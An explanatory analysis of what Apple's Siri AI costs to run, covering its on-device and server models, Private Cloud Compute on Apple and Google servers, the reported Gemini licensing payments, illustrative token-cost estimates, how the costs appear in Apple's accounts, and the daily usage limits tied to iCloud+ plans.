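Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* gives only a general principle for which requests leave the phone, which is that the servers are for work "more complex than on-device models can handle". Apple's June documents do not explain how the software judges complexity, or whether it tries a small model first and turns to a server when the answer is poor. These choices affect Apple's costs, because sending every doubtful request to a server means paying for many that the phone could have answered, while keeping too many on the phone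 saves money but makes some answers worse.

In July, Cook said only that "some percentage" of requests ran on the device. Rijo noted that on its next call, on 2 November, Apple still gave no measure of how often people used the features that depend on servers.

### Why the phone's memory matters

Apple built five models for the 2026 software. The table is based on Apple's descriptions of them. AFM stands for Apple Foundation Model. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

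| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | A small general model with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices | Dictation, expressive voices and other tasks, with 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | On servers with Apple's own chips | The "workhorse" for requests that need a server |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | On servers with Apple's own chips | Making and editing pictures |
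| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | On NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses tools |

A language model's parameters normally have to be in the device's working memory, or DRAM, while the model runs. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, 3 billion parameters take up about 1.5GB and 20 billion take up about 10GB. The iPhone 15 Pro, the oldest iPhone that supports Siri AI, has 8GB of working memory for everything it does.

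Apple gets around this in AFM 3 Core Advanced by keeping the whole model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps, and loading only the parts that a request needs. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time, which would take up 0.5GB to 2GB at four bits each.

Many large models use only some of their parameters at once, a design called a mixture of experts. They usually select a new set of "experts", or groups of parameters, for every token, but flash storage is too slow for that. Apple's model instead selects a set after processing the prompt and changes it only from time to time while generating the response. A large group of shared experts stays loaded throughout, which reduces how much data the phone has to move.

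Apple does not have to use a server to answer requests that this model can handle. But the model runs only on the most capable devices, and older supported phones have just the 3-billion-parameter model. The same question could therefore cost Apple money when it comes from an older phone but not when it comes from a new one. Apple has not said how often that happens.

Apple already uses this saving to sell computers. On the July call, chief financial officer Kevan Parekh said that Disney's creative teams were running AI on Macs partly to reduce "overall cloud token costs", according to Snell's transcript. The costs were Disney's, but the remark shows that Apple's management was thinking about on-device AI as a way to save money. That makes it more likely that cost was part of what Cook meant by a "competitive weapon".

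### Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's servers and Google's

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 with five requirements, which it says have not changed. Servers must use a person's data to answer the request and not keep it afterward. Technical controls must enforce the promises, so that users do not have to rely on company policy. Nobody, including Apple's staff, may have special access to a running server. An attacker should not be able to single out one person's requests. Outside researchers must be able to inspect the software, which Apple publishes.

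Until 2026 the system ran entirely on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. AFM 3 Cloud and the image model still do. For AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple extended the system to Google Cloud, where NVIDIA says its Blackwell chips run the models. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, by Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), describes a serving platform that the two companies built together. Cook did not name an outside provider when Wamsi Mohan asked about third-party cloud in July, but Apple had named one seven weeks earlier.

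The restaurant question would probably go to AFM 3 Cloud, on Apple's own servers. A request to compare three restaurants, check everyone's calendar and draft an invitation would more likely go to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, on Google's servers. Apple has not published how requests are split between the two. InfoQ (2026) called the use of Google's servers an expansion rather than a migration, because Apple's own servers keep running in parallel. It also reported that the companies had not disclosed the financial terms or how much capacity Apple had committed to.

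Apple has good reason to be selective about which requests it sends to the larger model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Its human graders were only about 10% more satisfied overall with that model's text answers than with AFM 3 Cloud's, and the gain in mathematics was about 14%. For a simple question, that is a small improvement if the answer costs several times as much.

The privacy rules probably also add to the cost. Apple keeps a permanent record of every piece of Google hardware in the system, and it requires at least two independent checks on the software for the most sensitive components. It therefore can't simply rent the cheapest data-center chips available. Apple doesn't say how much these precautions cost.

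### What Apple gets from Google and what it reportedly pays

Google (2026) announced in a joint statement with Apple on 12 January that Apple's next models would be based on "Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" under a multi-year agreement. Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. Private Cloud Compute could also mean Google's data centers, but this did not become known until June, and many readers took the statement to mean Apple's own servers. 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal* described it that way a few days after the announcement.

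Accounts differ on what Apple licensed. Apple says it used the technology behind Gemini to build its own models. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Apple's models were distilled from Gemini models. Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the output of another. But shortly before the June announcement, The Information reported that some Siri requests would run in Google Cloud on a licensed version of Gemini itself, according to *Report details Apple’s plan to use Nvidia chips for the Gemini-powered Siri* (Mendes, 2026). Apple then confirmed the use of Google Cloud but described the model there as one of its own. Both descriptions may refer to the same model, since "a licensed version of Gemini" could easily mean one that Google and Apple had adapted together.

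The companies have never published a price. What is known about the payment comes from unnamed people and one analyst:

- In November 2025, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported that Apple planned to pay about that much for a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters.
- In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that the deal would take the form of a cloud computing contract, which could lead Apple to pay "several billion dollars to Google over time". Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features* quotes the passage.
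- Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management estimated that the contract was worth $5 billion to Google, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Google Gemini Deal Could Be Worth $5 Billion* (2026).

9to5Mac thought several billion dollars over several years was consistent with about $1 billion a year, but quite different annual amounts would also fit because the length of the contract isn't public. When the two companies confirmed the deal, Bloomberg repeated its $1 billion figure in *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) but noted that they had not disclosed the terms. The investor newsletter Cape Fear Advisors later calculated in *Apple, Adding It Up* (2026) that Apple's new licensed assets were worth roughly three times that much a year, though Apple's annual report does not identify the licenses.

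None of these reports establishes whether Apple pays a fixed fee or one that grows with use. If Apple pays a flat $1 billion a year, someone who asks Siri AI a hundred questions a day doesn't increase what Apple owes Google. If Apple pays for the computing it uses, each of those questions that reaches Google's servers adds to the bill. Cloud contracts often combine the two, with a minimum payment that covers a certain amount of computing and a further charge for any use above it. Heavy users would then add to Apple's bill only after it had used the computing covered by the minimum.

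Bloomberg's round annual figure sounds like a fixed fee for the technology. The Financial Times' "cloud computing contract" sounds more like payment for servers, and Apple does use servers at Google. The most likely arrangement is a combination of the two, with at least part of the bill rising with use, but this is a guess from two short descriptions written before Apple had released anything.

Heavy users would still cost Apple money even if its payment to Google were fixed. AFM 3 Cloud runs on servers that Apple has to buy, power and eventually replace, and Apple needs more of them as requests increase.

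### Why the cost rises with use

Apple pays for servers to run ordinary online services too, but delivering a text message takes very little computing.

A common rule of thumb is that a language model performs two operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 3 billion active parameters therefore performs about 6 billion operations per token, or about 1.8 trillion for a 300-token answer, not counting the work of reading the question. The server models are presumably larger. Apple can rarely reuse an answer, because the next person has different messages and a different question.

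Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. The model can process many tokens of a question at once, but it generates its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. Companies that sell access to their models therefore tend to charge several times as much for output.

These costs give a simple formula:

**daily cost = requests × share sent to servers × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)**

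The formula makes the cost per request look more even than it is. A server that Apple owns costs almost as much when it is idle as when it is busy, so an extra request at four in the morning costs almost nothing. An extra request at the busiest time of day can cost more, because Apple has to have enough servers to handle the peak. Apple said on the support page it published in September that usage limits could vary with "request complexity" and "system demand". Varying the limits this way would help it avoid buying servers needed for only a few busy hours.

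The cost of a conversation grows faster than its length, because a model generally has to process the whole conversation again to answer each follow-up question. Suppose someone asks ten questions of 100 tokens each and gets answers of 300 tokens each. The person has written 1,000 tokens, but the model has processed a total of 19,000 tokens of input to produce the ten answers. Some companies reduce this expense by saving part of the work between messages. Apple's promise not to keep users' data on its servers probably makes that harder.

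Tasks with several steps have the same problem. Suppose the model starts with 2,000 tokens of input and needs five steps to finish. At each step it writes 300 tokens and a search or an app returns another 700, all of which are added to the input for the next step. Altogether the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,500. At $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, the task costs 0.8 cents, about seven times the 0.11 cents for a single 300-token answer with the same starting input. The task may also run on AFM 3 Cloud Pro, where each token probably costs Apple more.

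Companies often charge for pictures by the image, so the formula doesn't fit them well. Most image generators start with random noise and refine the whole picture over many passes, running the model each time. People also tend to ask for several versions before they get one they like. That makes image generation a natural choice for the daily limits Apple announced in June.

### What 2.5 billion requests a day might cost

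John Ternus, Cook's successor, said on the November call that Siri received more than 2.5 billion requests every day. That number can't go straight into the formula because, as Rijo pointed out, it covers all of Siri and not just Siri AI. *Apple Says Users Make 2.5 Billion Siri Requests Daily* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Lilian Rincon, an Apple vice president, gave the same figure at an event on 9 September, five days before Siri AI came out in beta. Nearly all of those requests must therefore have gone to the old Siri.

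Apple also has more than 2.5 billion active devices, so each device averages about one request per day. Many of those devices can't run Siri AI, and many of the requests are presumably for timers and alarms. But people who have Siri AI may make many more requests, and longer ones.

The following table still uses the figure, to show what the cost would be if all those requests went to Siri AI. It is an illustration, not an estimate of Apple's actual bill, and the shares and token counts are assumptions. The prices are what developers paid in late 2025 for three small and mid-sized models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the low case, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in the middle case and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in the high case.

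| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Share sent to servers | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Input tokens per request | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Output tokens per request | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Input price per million tokens | $0.10 | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Output price per million tokens | $0.40 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| Cost per server request | $0.00009 | $0.0011 | $0.013 |
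| Cost per day | $22,500 | $825,000 | $19.5 million |
| Cost per year | $8.2 million | $301 million | $7.1 billion |

In the middle case, 750 million requests a day reach a server. Each costs $0.0005 for input and $0.0006 for output, for a total of $825,000 a day.

The high result is almost 900 times the low one, although no single assumption differs by more than a factor of 16. Because the factors multiply, moderate errors in each produce a very large error in the result. Cook called the balance between cost and upgrades "a bit uncertain", but this range suggests the uncertainty may be larger than that.

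Public prices include the seller's profit, which Apple avoids on its own servers but presumably not on Google's. The table also leaves out pictures, web searches, the cost of training the models and any license fee. Most Siri requests in late 2026 can't have gone to Siri AI, so even the middle case is probably too high for the first few months.

The same numbers are more useful for estimating the cost of a single heavy user. Someone who makes 100 server requests a day makes 3,000 in a month, which would cost Apple $0.27 in the low case, $3.30 in the middle case and $39 in the high case. If that user paid $9.99 a month for the 2TB plan, Apple would have $6.69 left for storage and everything else in the middle case. In the high case it would lose about $29 a month, which is a good reason not to promise unlimited use.

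Upgrades could also help pay for everyone else's use of the AI. A customer who moves from the 200GB plan to the 2TB plan pays $7 more a month, or $84 a year. About 3.6 million such upgrades would bring in the $301 million needed in the middle case, ignoring the cost of the extra storage and of the AI those customers use. The high case would take about 85 million upgrades.

### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks and dearer memory

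Prices per token have been falling. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model in July 2026. This doesn't directly reduce Apple's costs, because Apple runs its own models. But it is a sign that providers can serve models more cheaply or are willing to earn less from them, and either would help Apple when it negotiates with Google.

Apple is also making its own models cheaper to run. It compressed all five by training them to work with less precise numbers, which take up less memory. Better models on the phone also help because they can handle more requests without a server. When Apple's graders compared the new AFM 3 Core with its 2025 predecessor on text, they preferred the new model's answer 45.6% of the time and the old one's 23.3%. The new model should therefore let some more requests stay on the phone, but the result doesn't show how many because Apple did not compare it with the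 server models.

Longer tasks, however, raise the cost of a request. The five-step task above costs about seven times as much as a single answer, so token prices would have to fall by 86% to cancel out the difference. Ternus said in November that Siri AI was "primarily request-based today" but that its design gave Apple "real room to expand its capabilities". Rijo took this to mean that Siri AI could become an assistant that acts across apps. If it does, people could use many more tokens without making more requests, and the number of daily requests would become an even worse guide to the cost.

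Memory chips have become much more expensive, a rise Cook described on the July call as a "hundred-year flood", according to Snell's transcript. Apple paid more for memory in the March quarter than in the December quarter, and significantly more again in the June quarter. Cook expected a further increase by September and said market prices would keep rising after that. Three companies supply most of the world's DRAM. Cook said Apple was considering all its options.

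Cook was talking mainly about the memory in Apple's products, but AI servers also need a lot of memory. In its November annual report, Apple added a warning that its AI business depended on having enough computing capacity and that the market had seen "constrained supply, extended lead times, and increasing costs", Cape Fear Advisors reported. The warning also covers Apple's reliance on outside cloud companies, which may pass on their own chip costs.

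Higher memory prices also make it harder for Apple to avoid using servers. The most obvious way to answer more requests on the phone is to give it more working memory, which now costs much more than it did when Apple designed the iPhone 15 Pro. Keeping most of a model in flash storage reduces the working memory needed, but it doesn't help people whose current phones can't run AFM 3 Core Advanced. Apple will keep paying for servers to support those phones until their owners buy newer ones.

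## Where the cost appears in Apple's accounts

Apple does not publish what it spends on Siri AI or on AI as a whole. It records this spending in three parts of its accounts, each of which also covers many costs unrelated to AI.

### Research, cost of sales and capital expenditure

Operating expenses are the costs of running a company that aren't tied to particular sales. Most of Apple's are for research and development (R&D), which includes the pay of engineers who build AI models and the cost of the computing used to train those models.

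Cost of sales is what Apple spends to provide the products and services customers bought in the period. It includes spending on iPhone parts and on power for the data centers that store people's photos, as well as the cost of answering Siri AI requests from the public.

Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, such as buildings, factory equipment and servers. When Apple buys a server, the full price counts as capital expenditure at once, but Apple records it as an expense gradually, over the years it expects to use the machine. The yearly charge is called depreciation. It normally goes into R&D for servers that train models and into cost of sales for servers that handle customer requests.

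In July Cook mentioned the first two, operating expenses and "OCOGS", which presumably stands for other cost of goods sold.

### Buying servers or renting them

Suppose Apple could either buy servers that cost $1 billion and last five years, or rent the same capacity from another company for $250 million a year. These numbers are made up and leave out electricity and staff.

| | Apple buys | Apple rents |
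|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure in the first year | $1 billion | None |
| Cost of sales each year | $200 million | $250 million |
| Total cost over five years | $1 billion | $1.25 billion |

Renting removes $1 billion from capital expenditure and adds $250 million a year to cost of sales. Apple spends much less cash at the start, but its profit margin is slightly lower every year. It can also stop renting when the contract ends if Siri AI gets little use. Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its filing for the June quarter, warns that the company could overestimate or underestimate the computing it needs, and that either mistake could raise its costs.

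This is why Wamsi Mohan asked in July whether Siri AI would change Apple's capital intensity. Apple's capital expenditure was only 1.9% of its revenue in the fiscal year that ended on 26 September 2026, down from 3.1% the year before. That helps Apple produce a lot of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure), which totaled $136.1 billion for the year, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026). If Apple built many more data centers for Siri AI, free cash flow would fall first, and margins would follow as depreciation built up. If it rented capacity instead, both would fall gradually. Cook answered that Apple used a "hybrid model", so investors had to watch both measures.

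### Apple's capital spending and its rivals'

Apple's capital spending was $9.0 billion in fiscal 2026. The figures for the other companies are their planned capital spending for 2026, which Fortune reported in October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

| Company | Capital expenditure | Compared with Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | 24 times |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | 23 times |
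| Microsoft | About $170 billion | 19 times |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | 16 times |
| Apple | $9.0 billion | |

The gap in capital spending exaggerates the difference in how much AI computing the companies use for their own products, because Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out much of what they build. Apple is one of Alphabet's customers, so some of the hardware behind Siri AI counts as Alphabet's capital expenditure and appears in Apple's accounts only as a charge from Alphabet. Meta is the closest comparison of the four because it builds mainly for its own apps, and it still planned to spend 16 times as much as Apple.

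Apple's capital expenditure also fell by 29% from $12.7 billion the year before, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It was only slightly more than the year's depreciation of $8.7 billion. In *What Does Apple Do?*, Sean (2026) took this as a sign that Apple was replacing its existing assets. Those assets include stores, offices and factory tools as well as servers, so Apple could have been adding servers while spending less on other assets.

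Apple's R&D spending rose 32% over the year to $45.8 billion. Its long-term commitments to buy goods and services nearly doubled, from $13.3 billion to $24.8 billion. That total includes films and distribution rights, and Apple doesn't publish how much of it is for computing.

Licenses are another way to pay for AI without capital expenditure. Apple records a multi-year license as an intangible asset and expenses its cost over the license's term. Cape Fear Advisors reported that Apple's licensed assets rose from $16.1 billion to $29.6 billion in fiscal 2026. The yearly charge for all intangible assets was $4.9 billion, and Apple expects it to be $6.6 billion in fiscal 2027. Some of the increase may be for Google's models.

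### The June quarter

Operating expenses were $19.1 billion in the June quarter, 23% more than a year earlier. R&D accounted for about 80% of the increase. Apple attributed the higher R&D spending mainly to infrastructure, including investments in AI, and headcount. It did not say how much each contributed.

Services revenue was $30.7 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 75.6%, down 1.1 percentage points from the March quarter. Parekh, the chief financial officer, attributed the fall to "a different mix", meaning that less profitable services made up more of the revenue.

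Siri AI is unlikely to have caused it. Apple announced the assistant less than three weeks before the quarter ended, and only developers who got through the waitlist could use it. The margin had also been 75.6% in the June quarter of 2025, a year before Siri AI existed.

The March figures below come from Apple's (2026) quarterly report for that period. Sean calculated the September Services figures from Apple's filings, and the company-wide margin comes from the results Apple (2026) announced on 2 November.

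| | March quarter | June quarter | September quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services revenue | $30.98 billion | $30.74 billion | $31.57 billion |
| Services cost of sales | $7.22 billion | $7.49 billion | $7.59 billion |
| Services gross margin | 76.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Company gross margin | 49.3% | 50.1% | 47.9% |
| Company gross margin without tariff refunds | 49.3% | 48.1% | About 46.9% |

Apple's company-wide margin fell by 1.2 percentage points in the June quarter before counting refunds of US tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down, and rose once they were included. Parekh told Samik Chatterjee of J.P. Morgan that memory costs accounted for "more than 100%" of the fall, according to Snell's transcript.

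Higher memory prices can account for more than the whole fall in margin because other factors partly offset them. Apple was still using some memory it had bought earlier at lower prices, other components had become cheaper, and its product mix was more profitable. Without these factors, higher memory prices would have reduced the margin by more than 1.2 points.

Parekh's explanation doesn't rule out a small cost for AI servers, since the savings could have outweighed that too. But such a cost would be hard to detect in the company-wide margin. Services brought in only 28% of Apple's revenue in the June quarter, so a one-point drop in the Services margin would lower the company-wide margin by less than 0.3 points, and the effect of memory prices could easily obscure a change that small.

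They are likely to keep doing so. Apple forecast a company-wide margin of 45% to 46% for the December quarter. *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026), a set of notes on the November results, attributes this further drop entirely to memory. Cape Fear Advisors attributed most of it to memory, which is safer because Parekh said on the same call that Siri AI would also affect the margin.

### What Apple said in November

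On the 2 November call, Ternus said that people who used Siri AI heavily would be able to buy more. Parekh said that as Apple offers Siri AI to more customers, "the associated cloud costs will be recognized through services cost ...", so the cost of serving both free and paying users will reduce the profit Apple reports on Services. In July, Cook had said only that the spending was in several places.

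Parekh also said Apple would treat Siri AI as part of what people buy when they buy a device. Apple already does this with Maps, iCloud and the old Siri. It counts part of the device's price as revenue gradually over the device's life.

Suppose Apple decides that Siri AI accounts for $12 of the price of a $999 iPhone, and expects the phone to last four years. It leaves the $12 out of its revenue on the day of the sale, then adds $3 a year to Services revenue. The customer pays nothing extra. The phone costs the same to make, so the hardware looks slightly less profitable, while Services gains revenue to set against the cost of the servers.

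When analysts asked Cook about recovering the cost of Siri AI, he mentioned only iCloud+. Apple's accounts will also count part of the phone's price toward that cost, so they will show revenue for Siri AI even from someone who never buys an upgrade. That is reasonable for a free feature that Apple uses to sell phones.

Parekh said the revenue Apple defers from hardware sales would include an amount for Siri AI starting in the December quarter. Apple had $14.9 billion of deferred revenue of all kinds at the end of June and expected to recognize 64% of it within a year. An unusually large rise in that balance might roughly indicate the value Apple puts on Siri AI, though strong holiday sales would raise it too. The rise wouldn't show what the servers cost, because companies base deferred amounts on what a service would sell for.

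Apple also forecast operating expenses of $20.4 billion to $20.8 billion for the December quarter, 11% to 13% more than a year earlier. Rijo reported that Parekh attributed the increase to R&D, "in particular AI." The forecast includes the cost of developing AI, along with Apple's other operating expenses. Apple records the cost of running Siri AI in a different part of its accounts.

The growth looks small compared with the 23% in the June quarter, partly because R&D had already risen by 32% in the December quarter of 2025. The forecast is $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion more than Apple spent in the June quarter.

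### How many upgrades would pay for a point of margin

One percent of the June quarter's Services revenue is about $307 million, or $102 million a month. If Siri AI added that much to the cost of Services, Apple could try to recover it by selling iCloud+. When Cook spoke, the lowest price for increased access could have been $2.99 or $9.99 a month. The table uses US prices and ignores the cost of providing the plans.

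| What the customer does | Extra revenue per quarter | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starts paying $2.99 a month | $8.97 | 34.3 million |
| Starts paying $9.99 a month | $29.97 | 10.3 million |
| Moves from $2.99 to $9.99 | $21.00 | 14.6 million |
| Moves from $0.99 to $2.99 | $6.00 | 51.2 million |

Apple has more than 1.5 billion paid subscriptions, including those to other companies' apps. New subscribers would have to increase that number by about 0.7% at $9.99, or about 2.3% at $2.99. Either increase seems achievable over a year or two but would be a lot to expect in one quarter.

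The actual number of customers needed would be higher, because the extra storage and AI use would cost Apple money. If Apple kept the same share of this revenue as it does of Services revenue in general, it would need about a third more customers, or 45 million at $2.99 and 14 million at $9.99. People who already pay for a large plan may use more AI because their plan allows it, but they pay no more than before.

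Recovering the $307 million would also leave the Services margin lower, at 74.9% instead of 75.6%, because Services would earn the same profit on more revenue. To get back to 75.6%, Apple would need about $1.26 billion of extra revenue a quarter, or 42 million new subscribers at $9.99, even if serving them cost nothing. A lower margin therefore wouldn't prove that upgrades had failed to cover the cost of the servers.

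### Why nobody outside Apple can isolate the cost

Apple has not published enough to work out what Siri AI costs. It reports Services cost of sales as a single number that covers the App Store, Apple TV, music, payments, storage and now Siri AI. That number rose by $99 million between the June and September quarters, but Services revenue rose by $834 million, and growth in any of the other services could account for the higher cost. Siri AI was also on general release for only the last thirteen days of the September quarter.

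The accounts are still useful for ruling out extremes. If Siri AI handled all 2.5 billion daily Siri requests, it would cost between $8.2 million and $7.1 billion a year to run, according to the earlier estimates. The highest estimate would add almost $1.8 billion a quarter, raising Services cost of sales by 23% and lowering the Services margin by nearly six percentage points, which would be hard for analysts to miss. The middle estimate would add about $75 million a quarter, or 1% of Services costs, which would be lost in normal quarterly variation. The December quarter will be the first full one with Siri AI on general release, so if the assistant is very expensive to run, the cost should start to show in that quarter's results.

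A better estimate of the cost would require knowing how many people use Siri AI and how often their requests reach a server. Apple gave neither figure in November, and Sean reported that management would not say how the work is divided between devices, Private Cloud Compute and outside providers.

Even careful readers of the filings have made mistakes. In July, the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors estimated that Apple's new licenses were costing about five times what Bloomberg had reported for the Google deal. It cut the estimate to three times in November. It had also mistaken changes in a running total for the quarterly expense, which it corrected after the annual report gave the actual expense for the year.

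Income from upgrades is just as hard to separate. Apple had record revenue from cloud services in the June quarter, months before it published any AI allowances, so further growth won't prove that people are paying for AI. Snell reported that iCloud+ now also includes Apple TV and Apple Arcade in 100 countries. Some new subscribers will sign up to get Apple TV.

From the last quarter of fiscal 2028, a new US accounting rule will require Apple to publish how much depreciation, employee pay and amortization of intangible assets is included in certain expense lines. That should make the cost of its own servers and its licenses a little easier to estimate. The rule has no category for rented computing, so Apple may be able to leave it in the remainder, which it only has to describe in words.

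## How the daily limits and iCloud+ allowances work

Apple may not be able to predict what Siri AI will cost, but it can limit how much each person uses. By December 2026 it had published most of the rules for those limits, including how far each iCloud+ plan raises them. It had not published how many free requests people get, and the only figures come from people who examined test versions of its software.

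### How Apple's terms changed between September and November

In September, Apple said in a footnote that some features "are subject to" daily limits, as if the limits already applied. But on a support page that same month, Apple said it would introduce the limits "in the future" and that people would be able to get more access "for a fee". iClarified reported the paid option on 10 September, four days before Siri AI came out.

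Apple mentioned iCloud+ only in connection with the Home app, not that fee. AI features in the app, such as video summaries, would work with one camera on the 2TB plan, two on the 6TB and five on the 12TB. Apple's wording was vaguer than in June and did not rule out the separate AI add-on that some reporters had expected after Cook's remarks.

On the 2 November earnings call, Ternus said that Siri AI and photo editing on Apple's servers would be free up to a limit, and that paid "expanded access" would come later through iCloud+ (Quintet, 2026, *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use*).

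Apple published the details on 16 November, when it released the second beta of iOS 27.3 and rewrote its support page. *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026) quoted the new terms and copied Apple's table of plans. The iCloud+ increases would begin with the finished version of iOS 27.3.

Apple wrote that its terms applied from "the 2027 software releases". This seems to be a name for iOS 27 and the systems released with it, since Apple had used the same phrase in September, but Viticci, in *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027*, took it to mean that the limits would arrive in 2027. AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) reports that Apple released the third public beta of iOS 27.3 on 1 December and that the final version was due later that month. Most people were therefore not yet under the new limits.

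### Which requests count

Apple listed four categories of features with limits:

- Siri AI
- pictures, meaning Image Playground and photo tools such as Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects
- the server-side models that people can call from Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations
- other companies' apps, when they use Apple's models on Private Cloud Compute

Apple also wrote that the list was not complete, so it can add features later.

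Apple's daily limits apply only to advanced Siri requests, while everyday requests stay free and unlimited. Apple gave an example of each. In the everyday example, the user dictates the address of a party and Siri texts it to someone called Mark. In the advanced one, Siri has to search the user's information for the address and work out when Mark should leave home before texting him.

Apple has said that advanced requests are more complex, but has not explained exactly how it distinguishes them from other requests. TecStudio's *iOS 27.3 terá limite diário para recursos avançados de inteligência artificial* (2026) reported that features running on the device should remain unlimited. If only server use counts, a question that a newer phone can answer on the device could use some of the allowance on an older phone, and the owner might not know.

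Each category has its own limit, so someone who has reached the limit for making pictures can still talk to Siri AI. When people reach the Siri AI limit, they get a notification and Apple pauses their advanced requests. Until the limit resets or they upgrade to a bigger iCloud+ plan, they can still set timers and send texts, but they lose most of what distinguishes Siri AI from the old Siri.

The limit resets at midnight local time, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026). In September Apple had mentioned only a "time out period", without saying how long it would last. A fixed daily reset is easier to plan around, but it normally means that unused requests don't carry over to the next day.

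### How Apple counts a request

The most detailed account of how Apple counts use toward the daily limits comes from pdfu, a leaker who posted on X on 26 November after looking through the second beta of iOS 27.3. Apple counts calls to its servers, and one question can require several.

The software labels each unit a "token". IT之家's *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (2026) warned readers not to confuse these tokens with the pieces of text that language models process. Each one covers a single call to Private Cloud Compute, whether the answer is long or short. This report uses "unit" to avoid confusion.

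In pdfu's example, someone asks Siri AI to find a nearby bookshop that is open now. The request first goes to the AFM Cloud model, which plans what to do. This step uses one unit. While a search tool looks for bookshops, Siri opens a session with the larger AFM 3 Cloud Pro model, which uses a second unit. The larger model then receives the search results and writes the answer. More complex tasks can use three units.

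If pdfu is right, even a question this ordinary goes to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs on Google's servers. Apple describes that model as one for complex reasoning, so the company may depend on Google more than its description suggests.

Apple had to solve a privacy problem in order to count at all. It needs to know how much each customer has used, but it has promised that nobody can single out one person's requests on its servers. IT之家 described how the beta separates the two jobs:

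1. The phone contacts a service that knows who the user is but not what they are asking.
2. That service checks how much of the allowance remains and sends back a batch of single-use units, usually five.
3. The phone stores them and spends one each time it calls a server. The unit proves that the user has some allowance left without revealing who they are.
4. When the batch runs out, the phone asks for another.

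A phone can't use units that an iPad has already collected, so someone might reach the limit on one device while another still has a few units left.

The number of calls is also a crude measure of cost, because a call that summarizes a long note takes much more computing than one that answers in a sentence. IT之家 reported that Apple is planning a kind of refund that would charge less for simple requests, but that it was not working yet. In the beta, just starting a new conversation with Siri uses at least one unit, even if the user never sends anything, according to Marteklas (2026), in *Apple tnie limity dla nowej Siri. Darmowi użytkownicy dostaną marne ochłapy*. Marteklas hoped this was a bug, and it probably is.

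### What each iCloud+ plan adds

Apple gave the increases as multiples of a "Standard Device Limit" that it did not disclose. The last two columns use the leaked figure of 20 units a day for Siri AI.

| Plan | US price per month | Apple's published limit | Units on one device | Units on three devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Standard | 20 | 60 |
| 50GB | $0.99 | Standard | 20 | 60 |
| 200GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times | 40 | 80 |
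| 2TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times | 100 | 140 |
| 6TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times | 200 | 240 |
| 12TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times | 400 | 440 |

Apple wrote in June that "most" plans would include increased access, which evidently meant four of the five. The lowest price for more Siri AI is $2.99 a month, though some earlier reporting had made $9.99 seem plausible. Apple said the plans would keep their current prices, so people already paying for 200GB or more would get the increase automatically.

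The multiples are totals that include the free allowance. Apple's wording for the 2TB plan is "Up to 5× Standard Device Limit", and the leaked figures fit this reading. Marteklas reported that the four larger plans add 20, 80, 180 and 380 units. With the free 20 units included, the totals are 2, 5, 10 and 20 times the free allowance. If the multiples were added to the free allowance instead, the 12TB plan would provide 420 units on one device rather than 400.

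People with several devices get less than the multiples might suggest, because each device has its own free allowance but the whole account shares the extra units. Someone with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac has 60 free units a day, and the 2TB plan raises that to 140, which is only 2.3 times as many. Apple's claim of "up to" five times is accurate because any one of the three devices could use all 80 extra units and reach five times its own limit, but they couldn't all do so on the same day.

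A device always uses its own free allowance before drawing on the plan. This helps subscribers because asking a few questions on each device may not use any of the extra units, leaving them for the busiest device.

Families share the extra units too. When one member runs out of free use, their device starts drawing on the family's plan. None of the accounts of the beta mention a fixed share for each person, so the sharing appears to be first come, first served. That could cause arguments on a small plan. The 200GB plan adds 20 units a day, in four batches of five. In a family of six, the first four people to need a batch could take all 20 units, even if each used only one. This would rarely matter on the 2TB plan, which has sixteen batches.

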